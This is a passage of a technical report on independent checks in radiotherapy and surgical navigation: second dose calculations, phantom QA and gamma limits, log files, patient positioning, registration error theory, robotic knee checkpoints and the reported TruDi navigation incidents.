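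Keeping the beam model independent is harder. In *A hybrid method to improve efficiency of patient specific SRS and SBRT QA using 3D secondary dose verification*, the software's vendor helped to build custom beam models for seven matched accelerators, and the team verified them partly against more than 100 plans the clinic had already approved. This comparison is a sensible test for gross mistakes, but any adjustment that makes the second program agree better with the first also makes it more likely to repeat the first program's errors. Standard data from the manufacturer carry a related risk. In an abstract for the *Abstract Book PART II* (2026) of ESTRO, the European society for radiotherapy, Eduard Gershkevitsh describes a general push by vendors towards preconfigured beam models. If both programs start from the same standard data, both will be wrong about a machine that departs from the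 standard.

AAPM Task Group 219 (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues) gave guidance on second calculations in its 2021 report, *Independent Dose and MU Verification for IMRT Patient Specific Quality Assurance*. According to *Generation, validation, and benchmarking of a commercial independent Monte Carlo calculation beam model for multi-target SRS*, the group's action levels for the dose at a point depend on whether the tissue is uniform, whether one beam or several contribute, whether the dose is high or low, and how steeply the dose changes. A 5% disagreement in the middle of uniform tissue is a stronger sign of a fault than the same disagreement at the edge of a lung.

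Practice was looser before the report. The task group's 2012 survey found that about half of respondents accepted differences of up to 5% for IMRT, and 34% specified no limit for arc treatments. More than half calculated the dose at a single point, and only 6% compared whole three-dimensional distributions. A single point is a poor sample of a modulated plan. ICRP cites a study by Das and colleagues of 803 IMRT patients at five institutions. The median dose to the target was within 10% of the prescription for 96% of patients, but the dose at the usual reference point differed from the prescription by much more, perhaps because that point sometimes lies where the dose changes steeply.

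Whether a second calculation would have saved Jerome-Parks depends on which data it used. A program that started from the saved intensity pattern, as the second workstation did, would have confirmed the intended dose. A program that read the leaf positions from the file sent to the machine would have found none, calculated the dose for an open field and reported a very large discrepancy from the intended dose. A second calculation has to use the final file, after the last save and transfer, to protect against this kind of fault.

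An accident occurred in France between May 2004 and August 2005, when a hospital was changing from metal wedges to "dynamic" wedges. Metal wedges absorb part of the beam to tilt the dose, while dynamic wedges produce the same tilt by moving part of the collimator. The planning software was in English, and some operators misread an abbreviation and planned with metal wedges. They then copied the monitor units by hand to the machine and selected dynamic wedges. A metal wedge needs more monitor units than a dynamic one, up to 1.83 times as many in a 5 cm field with a 45° wedge. At least 23 patients received 20–35% too much radiation, and four died.

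The hospital had previously checked monitor units with a separate calculation and measured the delivered dose with diodes. It dropped both checks for the new technique because the calculation software could not handle dynamic wedges and the diode readings were harder to interpret. A recalculation that assumed metal wedges, as the plan did, would have agreed with the plan, whereas diodes would have measured the radiation actually delivered. ICRP advises increasing supervision when a technique is new and adapting old checks or designing replacements, however inconvenient that is.

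### Measuring the dose on a phantom

Many clinics also deliver each IMRT plan to a phantom before the patient's first session, a test medical physicists call *patient-specific quality assurance*. *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch and colleagues, 2018), the report of AAPM Task Group 218, describes the procedure. The planning system applies the patient's gantry angles, leaf positions and monitor units to a scan of the phantom and calculates the resulting dose. The machine then irradiates the real phantom, and software compares the detectors' readings with the calculation.

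The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), an American group that audits radiotherapy clinics, sent a questionnaire to all 2,861 institutions it monitored. *Survey results of 3D-CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* reports that the most common quality assurance tools were flat arrays of diodes (52.8%), measurements at one or more points (39.0%) and the treatment machine's built-in imaging panel (27.4%).

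The measurement tests the whole chain from the saved file to the moving leaves, which a calculation cannot do. But the phantom is usually a uniform block. Miften and colleagues point out that the measurement cannot test how the planning system handles bone and lung, whether the outlines are right or whether the patient is in position. *Comparison of dose calculated by an intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning system and an independent monitor unit verification program* noted in 2003 that it can also miss a mistake in the patient's external outline.

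Comparing the two sets of doses is harder than subtracting one from the other. Suppose that the dose falls by 10% per millimetre at the edge of a target. A harmless shift of 1 mm then produces a 10% difference at every point along that edge. The standard remedy, the *gamma index*, allows for small errors in position as well as in dose. For a measured point, the software considers the calculated points around it and works out for each one

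√[(distance ÷ distance tolerance)² + (dose difference ÷ dose tolerance)²].

The gamma index of a measured point is the smallest result from comparing it with the calculated points, and the point passes if the index is 1 or below. If the best match is 1 mm away and differs by 2% in dose, and the tolerances are 2 mm and 3%, the index is √(0.25 + 0.44), or 0.83. A harmless 1 mm shift at a steep dose edge also passes, because the software can find the same dose 1 mm away, which gives an index of at most 0.5.

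### Limits on the gamma index

Task Group 218 recommended tolerances of 3% in dose and 2 mm in distance, ignoring points that receive less than 10% of the reference dose. Miften and colleagues give a universal tolerance limit of 95% of points passing, below which the process is no longer operating normally and staff should investigate, and a universal action limit of 90%, below which the patient could be at risk.

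A plan can meet these limits and still contain an error that matters. The 3% is normally a percentage of the highest dose in the plan (global normalisation), so a point receiving a fifth of that dose can be wrong by 15% of its own value and still pass. The pass rate also doesn't show where the failures are. One common phantom has 1,386 diodes, so a plan could pass with 69 of them (5%) failing, all over a region the physician wanted to protect. Every point also passes if the machine delivers 2.5% too much dose everywhere.

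A clinic can also derive limits from its own past results. *Comprehensive validation of halcyon 2.0 plans and the implementation of patient specific QA with multiple detector platforms* gives the task group's formula. For pass rates, it puts the lower action limit at

100 − 3√[σ² + (100 − mean)²],

where the mean and the standard deviation σ come from the clinic's earlier plans. *Implementing log file‐based patient‐specific QA for VMAT plans* (2026) applied this approach to four systems, with tolerances of 3% and 2 mm:

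| System | Mean pass rate | Tolerance limit | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine log files (MobiusFX) | 98.61% | 95.38% | 94.75% |
| Imaging panel on the machine | 98.82% | 94.82% | 94.71% |
| ArcCHECK phantom | 97.89% | 92.95% | 91.54% |
| Octavius 4D phantom | 99.23% | 97.29% | 96.51% |

A pass rate of 94% would be normal on the ArcCHECK but warrant action on the other three systems. Readers can therefore conclude little from a pass rate unless they know which instrument produced it.

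The formula gives a more lenient limit to a clinic with more erratic results. A mean of 98.61% and a standard deviation of 1.07% give the log-file limit in the table. If the standard deviation doubled, the action limit would fall to about 92.3%. Miften and colleagues assume that the clinic already found and removed its systematic errors when it first set up the equipment. If it has not, limits calculated from its past results will be set as if those errors were normal.

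### Using the machine's own records

During a treatment, the accelerator repeatedly records its leaf positions, gantry angle and monitor units in a log file. Software can recalculate the dose for every session from this file, without a phantom. This covers faults in data transfer and hardware, which the 2019 study *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* lists as gaps in checks that only recalculate the plan.

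However, the log comes from the machine's own sensors. If a leaf's sensor is off by 2 mm, the log will show the leaf in its planned position when it is actually 2 mm away. Whether the check catches an error also depends on what the software compares. In New York, the machine followed the file it received, so comparing delivered with planned leaf positions might have found nothing wrong. Calculating the dose from the log and comparing it with the approved dose would have revealed the error after one session instead of three.

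*Is it still necessary to perform measured based pre‐treatment patient‐specific QA for SRS HyperArc treatments?* compared a recalculation, a log-file check and two detector systems on 30 plans for radiosurgery, which delivers very high doses to small targets. The methods agreed, and every plan passed. This is weak evidence for dropping any of the methods, because none of the plans had a known fault that could be used to test which methods would find it.

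### Calibration and outside audits

Physicists calibrate the beam to guard against a uniform error in dose. They place an ion chamber in a tank of water, deliver a set number of monitor units and compare the reading with the expected dose. A standards laboratory has calibrated the chamber, so the clinic measures dose on the same scale as other clinics. Staff then run quicker checks, typically every day.

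Between checks, every patient's dose depends on the machine staying stable. Internal interlocks should stop the beam if its output drifts, but ICRP warns that users usually cannot see what tolerances the manufacturer has set. It advises clinics to test these interlocks, especially after repairs.

A calibration error is the clearest example of a common-cause failure in this field. It affects every patient, and the clinic's other instruments may not reveal it. If physicists calibrate a detector array with a beam whose dose they have misjudged, the array's readings will then match the planning system's doses despite the error. The miscalculated dose rate in Costa Rica was a calibration error.

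An outside audit checks the clinic's work with a measurement the clinic did not make. IROC sends a phantom shaped like part of the body, with dosimeters inside. The clinic scans it, plans a treatment and irradiates it as it would a patient, then returns it to IROC, which reads the dosimeters. A 2017 study by Kerns and colleagues, cited in another abstract in the ESTRO volume, reported in its title that planning-system calculation errors were present in most of the phantom failures. Gershkevitsh likewise links poor audit results to the way planning systems model the leaves. Audits are good at finding such persistent faults, but they sample so few treatments that they will almost never catch a one-off fault like the lost leaf positions.

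### The dispute over measuring every plan

Researchers can also use IROC's phantoms to test clinics' own checks. A clinic runs its usual pre-treatment measurement on the plan for the phantom, and IROC's reading then shows whether the delivered dose was acceptable. Researchers can then compare the faulty deliveries that the clinic's measurement flagged with those that a recalculation would have flagged.

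Kry and colleagues compared the two methods and concluded in their title that independent recalculation "outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans". The Task Group 219 report cites studies in which pre-treatment measurement had a sensitivity of only 5%. Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) disputes the finding. Sun Nuclear makes detector arrays and also sells recalculation software.

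The same company hosted a debate on the question in 2026, reported in Physics World's *Redefining radiotherapy QA*. Victor Hernandez, of the Hospital Universitari Sant Joan de Reus in Spain, argued that measuring each plan is "not sensitive, not efficient and just not working", and that a simple second calculation is ten times better at finding failures.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans are faulty. A measurement with 5% sensitivity would catch one of them, and a recalculation ten times as sensitive would catch ten and miss ten. If the recalculation also wrongly flagged 1% of the 980 good plans, it would produce about ten false alarms in addition to the ten correct detections. At 5%, it would produce 49 false alarms.

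Under Hernandez's scheme, clinics would still take some measurements. A clinic would define a "class solution" for each common type of treatment, setting the dose goals, the geometry and a limit on the plan's complexity, and would validate it with measurements. Every plan would then be recalculated, but only plans outside the class would also need a measurement. Every few weeks, physicists would deliver a fixed set of complex plans to confirm that the machine had not changed.

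Dirk Verellen, of the University of Antwerp and Iridium Netwerk in Belgium, conceded much of this. He described phantom measurements as "just recommissioning over and over again", since they mostly test whether the clinic set up its equipment properly. But he defended them as protection against errors nobody has thought of, comparing them to the reserve parachute that skydivers carry even when they have folded the main one carefully.

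Hernandez and Verellen are partly discussing different errors. The faulty deliveries in IROC's studies come largely from modest, persistent mistakes in dose calculation, which a second beam model is well suited to detecting and a uniform phantom with 3% tolerances can easily miss. Verellen worries about rare, gross faults. The phantom test in New York found one immediately, and a sensitivity of 5% for modest errors is a poor guide to how well measurement detects a missing collimator shape.

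Gross faults are also rare enough that a clinic could measure plans for years without finding one. In 2010, the *New York Times* described 621 radiotherapy errors in New York State. According to *NY Times article details radiation therapy errors* (Keen, 2010), the chairman of the American Society for Radiation Oncology replied that they amounted to 0.0046% of 13.6 million treatments over eight years. His calculation counts each session as a separate treatment, though one bad plan can affect several sessions, and it includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

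The evidence favours a second dose calculation for every plan, whether or not the clinic also measures the dose. The case for giving up routine measurement is weaker, and it depends on recalculating from the file the machine will follow and on using another check, such as a log-file calculation after the first session, to catch faults in delivery.

### Putting the patient in the right place

The dose distribution is fixed relative to the machine, so the patient has to be in the same position as on the planning scan. Staff usually scan the patient again on the treatment couch each day. Registration software, typically a conventional algorithm, shifts and sometimes rotates the new image until it best matches the planning scan. The result is a couch shift, such as 4 mm towards the head and 2 mm to the left. A therapist checks the overlaid images and accepts or corrects the match before the couch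 moves. The next section, on surgical navigation, explains how registration errors grow with distance.

The shift can be badly wrong even when the images seem to match. Neighbouring vertebrae look alike and lie only a few centimetres apart. If the patient starts too far up or down the couch, the software may line up one vertebra with the next, and the overlay can look convincing. The beam then treats the wrong level of the spine. Looking harder at the same small image may not help, but a longer image that includes a landmark, such as the lowest rib or the pelvis, lets staff count vertebrae.

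The couch position is a better independent check because it does not depend on the image match. If a patient has needed shifts of a few millimetres all week and the software proposes 30 mm, a soft limit can make staff stop and find out why. On the first day, when there is no history, staff can compare the couch position with the one in the plan.

ICRP describes a breast cancer patient whom staff treated with the couch 3 cm too low. They had mistaken the tattoos on her skin, which marked the origin of the scan's coordinates, for the centre of the treatment. Checking the distance from the radiation source to the skin or the couch position could have revealed the mistake, but nobody checked either. A physician did compare X-ray images from the treatment with the reference images and approved them, but was not used to computed reference images.

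Reference images can be wrong too. After an update, one planning system sometimes stretched them along the length of the body, which could displace the patient by up to twice the scan's slice spacing. In another case, someone selected "feet first" on a brain scanner when the patient had gone in head first. This reversed left and right in the images, and the patient received a high dose to the wrong side of the brain. Even careful matching to a faulty reference reproduces the fault, so ICRP recommends markers that distinguish left from right.

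Some software checks for such problems after each session. Physics World's *Automated checks build confidence in treatment verification* describes ChartCheck, a commercial program that compares delivered parameters with planned ones and records couch movements. Physicists at the University of California San Diego use it as a first filter, and it flags 10–15% of their charts. Clinicians have time to compensate for an error found after the first of thirty sessions, but radiosurgery may consist of a single session, in which case a check afterwards is too late to help that patient.

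### New plans while the patient waits

Organs change shape between sessions, so in *online adaptive radiotherapy* staff make a new plan while the patient lies on the couch, which gives them minutes for work that otherwise takes days. They take a scan, a learned model outlines the organs, a physician or trained therapist corrects the outlines, and an optimiser calculates new leaf positions and monitor units. The patient needs to stay still throughout, because the new plan fits only the anatomy on that scan.

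A phantom measurement before treatment is impossible, since the patient occupies the couch. The other checks can be divided between the time before the beam comes on and the time after it:

| Check | When | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the outlines | Before the beam | Visible gaps and wrong edges | Plausible errors that a hurried reviewer accepts |
| Second dose calculation | Before the beam | Calculation errors, missing leaf positions | Wrong outlines, faults in the machine |
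| Comparison with the original plan | Before the beam | Sudden changes in monitor units or organ size | Errors already in the original |
| Calculation from log files | After the session | Leaf, gantry and output faults | Wrong outlines, faulty sensors |
| Phantom measurement of the day's plan | After the session | Delivery faults | Wrong outlines, patient movement |

Four of the five checks give little protection against a wrong outline. The dose statistics will look good for the wrong region, as they did for the wrong margins in the MD Anderson test. Catching the error depends almost entirely on the person correcting the AI's drawing under time pressure. Guberina and colleagues found in this setting that supervised outlines depended strongly on the AI's first version.

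An outlining error in one session of twenty affects 5% of the total dose, but a model that consistently leaves out the same strip of tissue may do so in all twenty. A reviewer who accepted the omission in one session has little reason to question it in the next.

In the 2026 debate, Verellen criticized companies for selling adaptive systems as products a department can put into use within weeks, before it has procedures or trained staff. He wants dose measurement during treatment to be developed until it works in real time. Such a runtime monitor could stop the beam, but it may not detect every error. In 2021, Sun Nuclear disputed a claim that measurements made during treatment cannot detect a patient 2 cm out of position.

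Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna argues in ESTRO's 2026 abstracts that average accuracy is an inadequate test of AI components, because their performance can vary significantly between hospitals with different scanners and patients. He recommends that each hospital validate a model on its own cases, run it first in "shadow mode", where its output does not affect treatment, and then monitor it for any decline. Hospitals can then do much of the checking in the months before the patient arrives, when they have time for it.

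### Predicting the result of the test

A learned model might predict whether a plan would pass a phantom measurement. In *A feasibility study of deep learning prediction model for VMAT patient-specific QA*, Miao, Xu and Men (2025) trained a neural network on arc plans that their Beijing hospital had already measured on an ArcCHECK phantom. The network predicted each plan's pass rate from two calculated dose maps of the phantom's detector surface, one from the planning system and one from an independent Monte Carlo program. Of 710 plans, the researchers used 426 for training, 142 for tuning and 142 for the final test.

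With tolerances of 3% and 2 mm, the predictions differed from the measured pass rates by 1.9 percentage points on average. The correlation was 0.72, so the model accounted for about half of the variation between plans. The area under the curve was 0.92, which means the model gives a randomly chosen failing plan a worse score than a randomly chosen passing plan 92% of the time.

An average error of nearly two points is small enough for sorting plans. A physicist with time for ten measurements a week could measure the ten plans with the worst predictions, and a planner could simplify a plan before approval if it seemed likely to fail. The error matters more when the decision is about a single plan close to the 95% line. The data also came from one hospital and one model of accelerator, so another clinic would need to repeat the test on its own machine.

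The model works from calculated doses and receives no information about the machine on the day, which is a problem if its prediction replaces the measurement. If a leaf motor wears out overnight, the real pass rate will drop but the prediction will stay the same. Miao and colleagues say that calculation cannot yet replace measurement, because software may not detect some delivery faults.

The model is trained to predict the result of the phantom test, so even a perfect prediction would miss the errors that the test misses. If the measurement catches 5% of unacceptable plans, a network that predicted every measurement exactly would also catch 5%. Readings from outside audits would be a more useful training target because they are much closer to the dose a patient would receive, but far fewer of them exist.

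## Surgical navigation and robots: matching the image to the patient

A surgeon working deep in the skull or inside a joint often cannot see what lies around the tip of the instrument. A navigation system shows the tip as a crosshair on the patient's scan and updates it as the instrument moves. The displayed position is the parameter that the surgeon or a robotic arm acts on. Radiotherapy staff use registration, which matches the image to the patient, to shift the couch before the beam comes on. A surgeon, however, relies on one registration for much of an operation, and an error in it affects every position on the screen.

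### Tracking and tool calibration

Many systems track instruments with an infrared camera that detects small markers on the handle. Others use a weak magnetic field and a coil inside the instrument, which works even where a camera can't see. Staff fasten a reference array, a rigid frame with its own markers, to the patient's head or bone. The software measures every position relative to this array, so the patient can move without making the display inaccurate, as long as the array moves too.

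Early systems used jointed mechanical arms. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, recalls that the arms were accurate but awkward in the operating room. In 1991 the tracking company Northern Digital proposed infrared tracking, with a reference on the head, to his group at Vanderbilt University.

The camera locates the markers on the handle, but the surgeon needs to know where the tip is. Tool calibration measures the offset between them. In a common method, someone holds the tip in a small dimple and swings the handle around. The markers then move on a sphere centred on the tip, so the software can calculate the offset. If a 200 mm instrument later bends by one degree near the handle, its tip will be 3.5 mm away from where the screen shows it.

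### Registration by points and surfaces

The tracker measures positions in the room, and the scan has its own coordinates. To match the two, staff often use markers called *fiducials*, which they stick to the patient's skin or screw into bone before the scan. The markers show up on the scan, and in the operating room the surgeon touches each one with a tracked pointer. This gives the software two lists of matching points.

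The software then looks for a rigid transformation, meaning a rotation and a shift that leave all distances within the body unchanged. It subtracts each list's average position from its points, finds the rotation that minimizes the sum of squared distances between matching points, and shifts one average onto the other. Fitzpatrick's version takes six lines of code and involves no learning. It has to exclude reflections, because a reflection of four nearly coplanar markers can sometimes fit better than the true rotation while putting targets on the wrong side of the plane.

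Surface matching uses no markers. The surgeon runs a pointer or a laser over the face or the exposed bone, and the software fits the collected points to the same surface on the scan. In a paper on registration in surgical guidance, Fitzpatrick argues that frames bolted to the skull, markers and surface matching all have similar patterns of error because they all match points in the image to points in the room.

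Some steps in matching the image to the patient now use learned models. *Automated fiducial marker detection and localization in volumetric computed tomography images* describes a deep learning method for finding the markers in a CT scan. In *Frameless Registration Method Using a Depth Camera for Robot-Assisted Stereotactic Brain Surgery*, Google's MediaPipe software found 468 points on the face in both an MRI scan and a picture from a depth camera. The researchers used these points to guide a robot arm to a target on a 3D-printed head.

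Other AI models build the anatomy that the surgeon sees. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes TESSA, a navigation system for keyhole joint surgery that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in July 2026. Its AI makes a 3D model of the patient's joint from an MRI or CT scan, and the system overlays the model on live video. If the AI draws the edge of a bone in the wrong place, the overlay will be wrong there even when the registration is perfect. The error figures that engineers usually quote for navigation do not include this kind of mistake.

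### Three errors

Those errors have similar names and are easy to confuse.

- *Fiducial localization error* (FLE) is the distance between a marker's true position and the position that someone measured for it. It arises both on the scan and in the room.
- *Fiducial registration error* (FRE) is the distance that remains between matching markers after the software has aligned them. Systems usually display its root-mean-square value over all the markers.
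- *Target registration error* (TRE) is the distance between where the system places a point of surgical interest and where that point really is.

The surgeon needs to know the target registration error (TRE), which is the alignment error at the surgical target. The screen often shows the fiducial registration error (FRE) instead, which is the alignment error at the markers, because the software can calculate it from the marker positions it already has.

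Fitzpatrick and his colleagues published two formulas in 1998 that relate both errors to the FLE. MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a page from a University College London course, sets them out for *N* markers:

mean FRE² = (1 − 2/*N*) × mean FLE²

mean TRE² ≈ (mean FLE²/*N*) × [1 + ⅓ × (*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²)]

The subscripts refer to the three principal axes of the marker arrangement, which are perpendicular lines through its centre. *d* is the target's distance from each axis, and *f* is the markers' root-mean-square distance from that axis. The "1" in the square brackets comes from errors in the shift, which affect every point equally. The other terms come from errors in the rotation, which cause a larger error at the target the farther it lies from the axis and the closer together the markers are.

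With six markers, an FLE of 1 mm and an *f* of 50 mm about each axis, the TRE at the centre of the markers is √(1/6), or 0.41 mm, because every *d* is zero there. A target 150 mm from the centre along one axis has a *d* of zero for that axis and 150 mm for the other two. The sum in the formula is then 0 + 9 + 9, or 18, and the TRE is √(7/6), or 1.08 mm.

| Target's distance from the centre, along one axis | TRE | FRE |
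|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.41 mm | 0.82 mm |
| 50 mm | 0.53 mm | 0.82 mm |
| 100 mm | 0.78 mm | 0.82 mm |
| 150 mm | 1.08 mm | 0.82 mm |

The errors in the table are averages over many registrations. At 150 mm, about one registration in twenty would be off by more than 1.8 mm. An FLE of 1 mm is optimistic when a surgeon uses anatomical landmarks instead of markers. *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery* measured landmark errors in 12 brain operations and found 0.5 to 2.0 mm on the scan and 1.6 to 3.0 mm on the patient. Combining the two gives an FLE of roughly 1.7 to 3.6 mm. The errors in the table grow in proportion, so the TRE at 150 mm would be 1.8 to 3.9 mm.

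The formulas also show how to place markers. Fitzpatrick quotes the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett, who summed up the advice as using many markers, far apart, centred on the target and not in a line. Markers in a line give the software almost no information about rotation around that line. The markers can all lie in one plane, despite a common belief that they shouldn't. Fitzpatrick shows that four markers in a square predict a target's position at least as well as four in a tetrahedron with sides of the same length.

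Adding markers improves accuracy but raises the displayed fiducial registration error (FRE). With a fiducial localisation error (FLE) of 1 mm, going from four markers to ten reduces the target registration error (TRE) at the centre from 0.50 to 0.32 mm, while the FRE rises from 0.71 to 0.89 mm. A surgeon who picked the set-up with the lower FRE would choose the less accurate one.

### Why a low FRE is no reason for confidence

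The six markers in the example have 18 error components, three for each marker. A rigid fit can adjust three shifts and three rotations, so it absorbs six combinations of those errors and leaves twelve. The absorbed errors misplace the target, but the FRE measures only the remaining twelve. Their share of the total, 12/18, is the term 1 − 2/*N* in the formula.

If the localization errors are random, independent, normally distributed and equally large in every direction, the part the registration absorbs is statistically independent of the part that remains. A registration's FRE then gives no information about its TRE. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved this to a first approximation for every measure of how well the markers fit. He also simulated 100,000 registrations without the approximation, using four markers on top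 of the head and a target near the base of the skull, and found a correlation of 0.004 between FRE and TRE. *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants* reached the same conclusion by a different method.

Many surgeons find it hard to believe that FRE and TRE are uncorrelated, perhaps because their averages do rise together when a system locates its markers less accurately. Fitzpatrick's proof applies to one system with one level of localization error. When he pooled simulations with four different levels, a correlation appeared. FRE might therefore help a little in identifying the worse registrations if loose skin makes the markers much less reliable on some patients than on others. But it would be a weak guide for any one patient, and Fitzpatrick warns surgeons against cutting closer to an artery because the FRE is lower than usual.

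The FRE is still useful as an alarm, because a value far above normal suggests that a marker has moved or the equipment has a fault. To assess a system before it goes into use, a hospital can also average the squared FRE over many registrations and multiply by *N*/(*N* − 2). This gives an estimate of the squared FLE, which the hospital can then put into the TRE formula.

When the FRE is high, touching the worst-fitting marker again is better than deleting it, although some systems encourage deletion by highlighting that marker. In Fitzpatrick's simulations of 1,000 registrations, deleting the worst-fitting marker lowered the average FRE but raised the average TRE, because the fit lost a marker that was usually no less accurate than the others. If the surgeon missed the marker the first time, touching it again corrects the mistake and keeps the marker in the fit.

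Errors that all the markers share are worse, because the fit can absorb them completely. Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, point out that an error in calibrating the pointer affects every marker the surgeon touches with it. When they added a shared offset to about 200 simulated registrations, the average TRE rose and the FRE stayed about the same. A later check can also miss this common-cause failure. If the surgeon holds the pointer at the same angle as during registration, it will appear to touch landmarks correctly, but the drill or suction tube will appear in the wrong place.

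A better display would show the predicted target registration error (TRE) at the target. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes one that draws 95% error ellipses around the instrument tip and the target. The display uses a method from Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick's *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration* (2010), which allows the fiducial localization error (FLE) to differ between markers and directions. That matters with optical trackers, whose errors are about three times larger along the camera's line of sight than across it, according to Thompson and colleagues. But the prediction depends on the FLE that someone entered, and it will be wrong if a marker has slipped or the pointer is bent.

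### Checks in the operating room

*Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* notes that nobody can measure the target registration error (TRE) directly except at known markers or anatomical points. So surgeons usually check the match by touching an easily recognised landmark, such as the bridge of the nose or a bony ridge inside the nose, and seeing whether the crosshair lands on the same place in the scan.

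A marker that the software used for the fit is a poor landmark for checking it, because the fit has already aligned that marker. The best landmark lies close to the target, since one in the middle of the markers may look perfectly aligned while a target 150 mm away is off by several millimetres. A second landmark in another direction helps to reveal a rotation. Surgeons should ideally make the check with the instrument they are about to use.

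Touching a landmark can reveal an error of 5 mm but not one of 1 mm. In the neurosurgical study, the surgeon's error in locating landmarks on the patient was 1.6 to 3.0 mm. The navigation system can therefore pass this check in sinus surgery even when the instrument is too close to the carotid artery, which may be separated from it by only a thin layer of bone.

A registration that is accurate at first can become wrong later. If someone leans on the reference array and shifts it by 4 mm, every displayed position shifts too, but the FRE on the screen stays the same because it was calculated from the original fit. Staff can detect the shift by touching a fixed point again and comparing the reading with the first one. They usually do this before an irreversible step or when they suspect something has touched the array. Tracking the array can't detect soft tissue movement, such as the brain sagging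 when a surgeon opens the skull and fluid drains away, because the array is attached to the bone.

Repeat imaging can reveal that movement, but the new scan also needs registering, and soft organs offer few fixed points for this. *The effect of intraoperative imaging on surgical navigation* reports animal trials in which small burns marked the surface of the liver. A surgeon located the same spots on the CT model by eye, and the researchers measured the surgeon's errors against implanted markers.

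Hardware that both the scanner and the tracker can locate removes this manual step. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* describes such a frame for spinal surgery, fitted with five markers. The researchers measured the TRE at three other points on the frame, which is a fairer test than reporting the FRE. But those points were not in the spine, and the comparison deliberately left out errors from the pointer, so a surgeon should expect a larger error at a vertebra.

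### A knee replacement with a robotic arm

Robotic systems for joint replacement build several of these checks into the operation. Stryker's Mako system is a widely used example. Before the operation, the patient has a CT scan, software builds 3D models of the thigh and shin bones, and the surgeon chooses the implant's size and position. The system turns that plan into boundaries for the saw.

The surgeon pins a tracking array to each bone and inserts a separate small metal *checkpoint* into it. The surgeon then touches each checkpoint with the pointer, and the system records the checkpoint's position relative to that bone's array.

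The next step is registration. The surgeon rotates the thigh so the software can work out the centre of the hip, then touches the bony points on either side of the ankle, and then a series of points on the exposed bone. The software uses conventional geometry to fit these points to the models from the CT scan.

The surgeon then touches more points on the bone, and the screen shows how far the pointer tip is from the surface of the model. This tests the registration, but it detects only errors at right angles to the surface. If the model is shifted 2 mm sideways along a flat area, the tip will still appear to touch it. The points therefore need to lie on surfaces that face in different directions.

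Before cutting, the surgeon touches the checkpoints again. If a reading has changed by more than the tolerance, the array has probably moved and the surgeon has to register the bone again. With the arm, the system must also locate the saw blade relative to the camera, so staff check the blade against a known point too.

During the cut, the surgeon moves the saw by hand, and the arm resists movement beyond the planned boundary. This hard limit protects the patient if the surgeon's hand slips, but not if the registration is wrong, because the software uses the registration to position the boundary. If the registration is off by 3 mm, the arm will keep the saw within a boundary that is 3 mm out of place.

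The checks cover different faults, and passing one is no evidence about the others:

| Fault | FRE | Touching a new landmark | Touching a checkpoint again | New scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker badly measured | Often visible | Visible if the error there is large | Missed | Visible |
| Pointer wrongly calibrated from the start | Missed | Visible with another instrument | Visible with another instrument | Visible if the scan includes the instrument |
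| Array knocked after registration | Missed | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Soft tissue has moved | Missed | Visible only on that tissue | Missed | Visible |
| Implant planned in the wrong position | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Only a person who reviews the plan can catch an error in it before the cut. In a knee replacement, the surgeon has some chance of catching one because the bone is in plain view and a badly planned cut may look wrong, but a surgeon working through the nose sees far less.

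### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. A Reuters investigation from February 2026, which Tuoi Tre News ran as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined what happened afterward.

In the about three years the system was on the market before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system had allegedly given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid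 from the nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

Two other patients had strokes after an alleged injury to a carotid artery, one in June 2022 and the other in May 2023, and both have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, who had consulted for Acclarent since 2014, operated on both. One suit claims that he warned Acclarent of unresolved problems and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material sealed.

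Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

The reports can't show whether the risk per operation rose, because they do not include the number of operations. Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, and 100 in about four years is about 25 a year, or roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation would be unchanged. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and many incidents are never reported to it.

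The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail and cannot, on their own, show who or what was at fault. A crosshair in the wrong place could result from a poor registration, a bent instrument, a reference that moved, distortion of the tracking field or a software fault. Acclarent described the learned part of TruDi as identifying segments of the anatomy and calculating "the shortest, valid path between two points". Locating the instrument is a different function, so the AI is a less obvious cause of most of the alleged errors. The AI could still have contributed, because a software update can disrupt functions it was not meant to change, and a surgeon may rely more on a screen that shows a suggested path.

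Records from the operations could settle much of this. If the system had saved the positions of the registration points, the landmark checks and the software version, investigators could replay a case and see whether the error was present before the surgeon approached the artery.

### Recalls of AI devices

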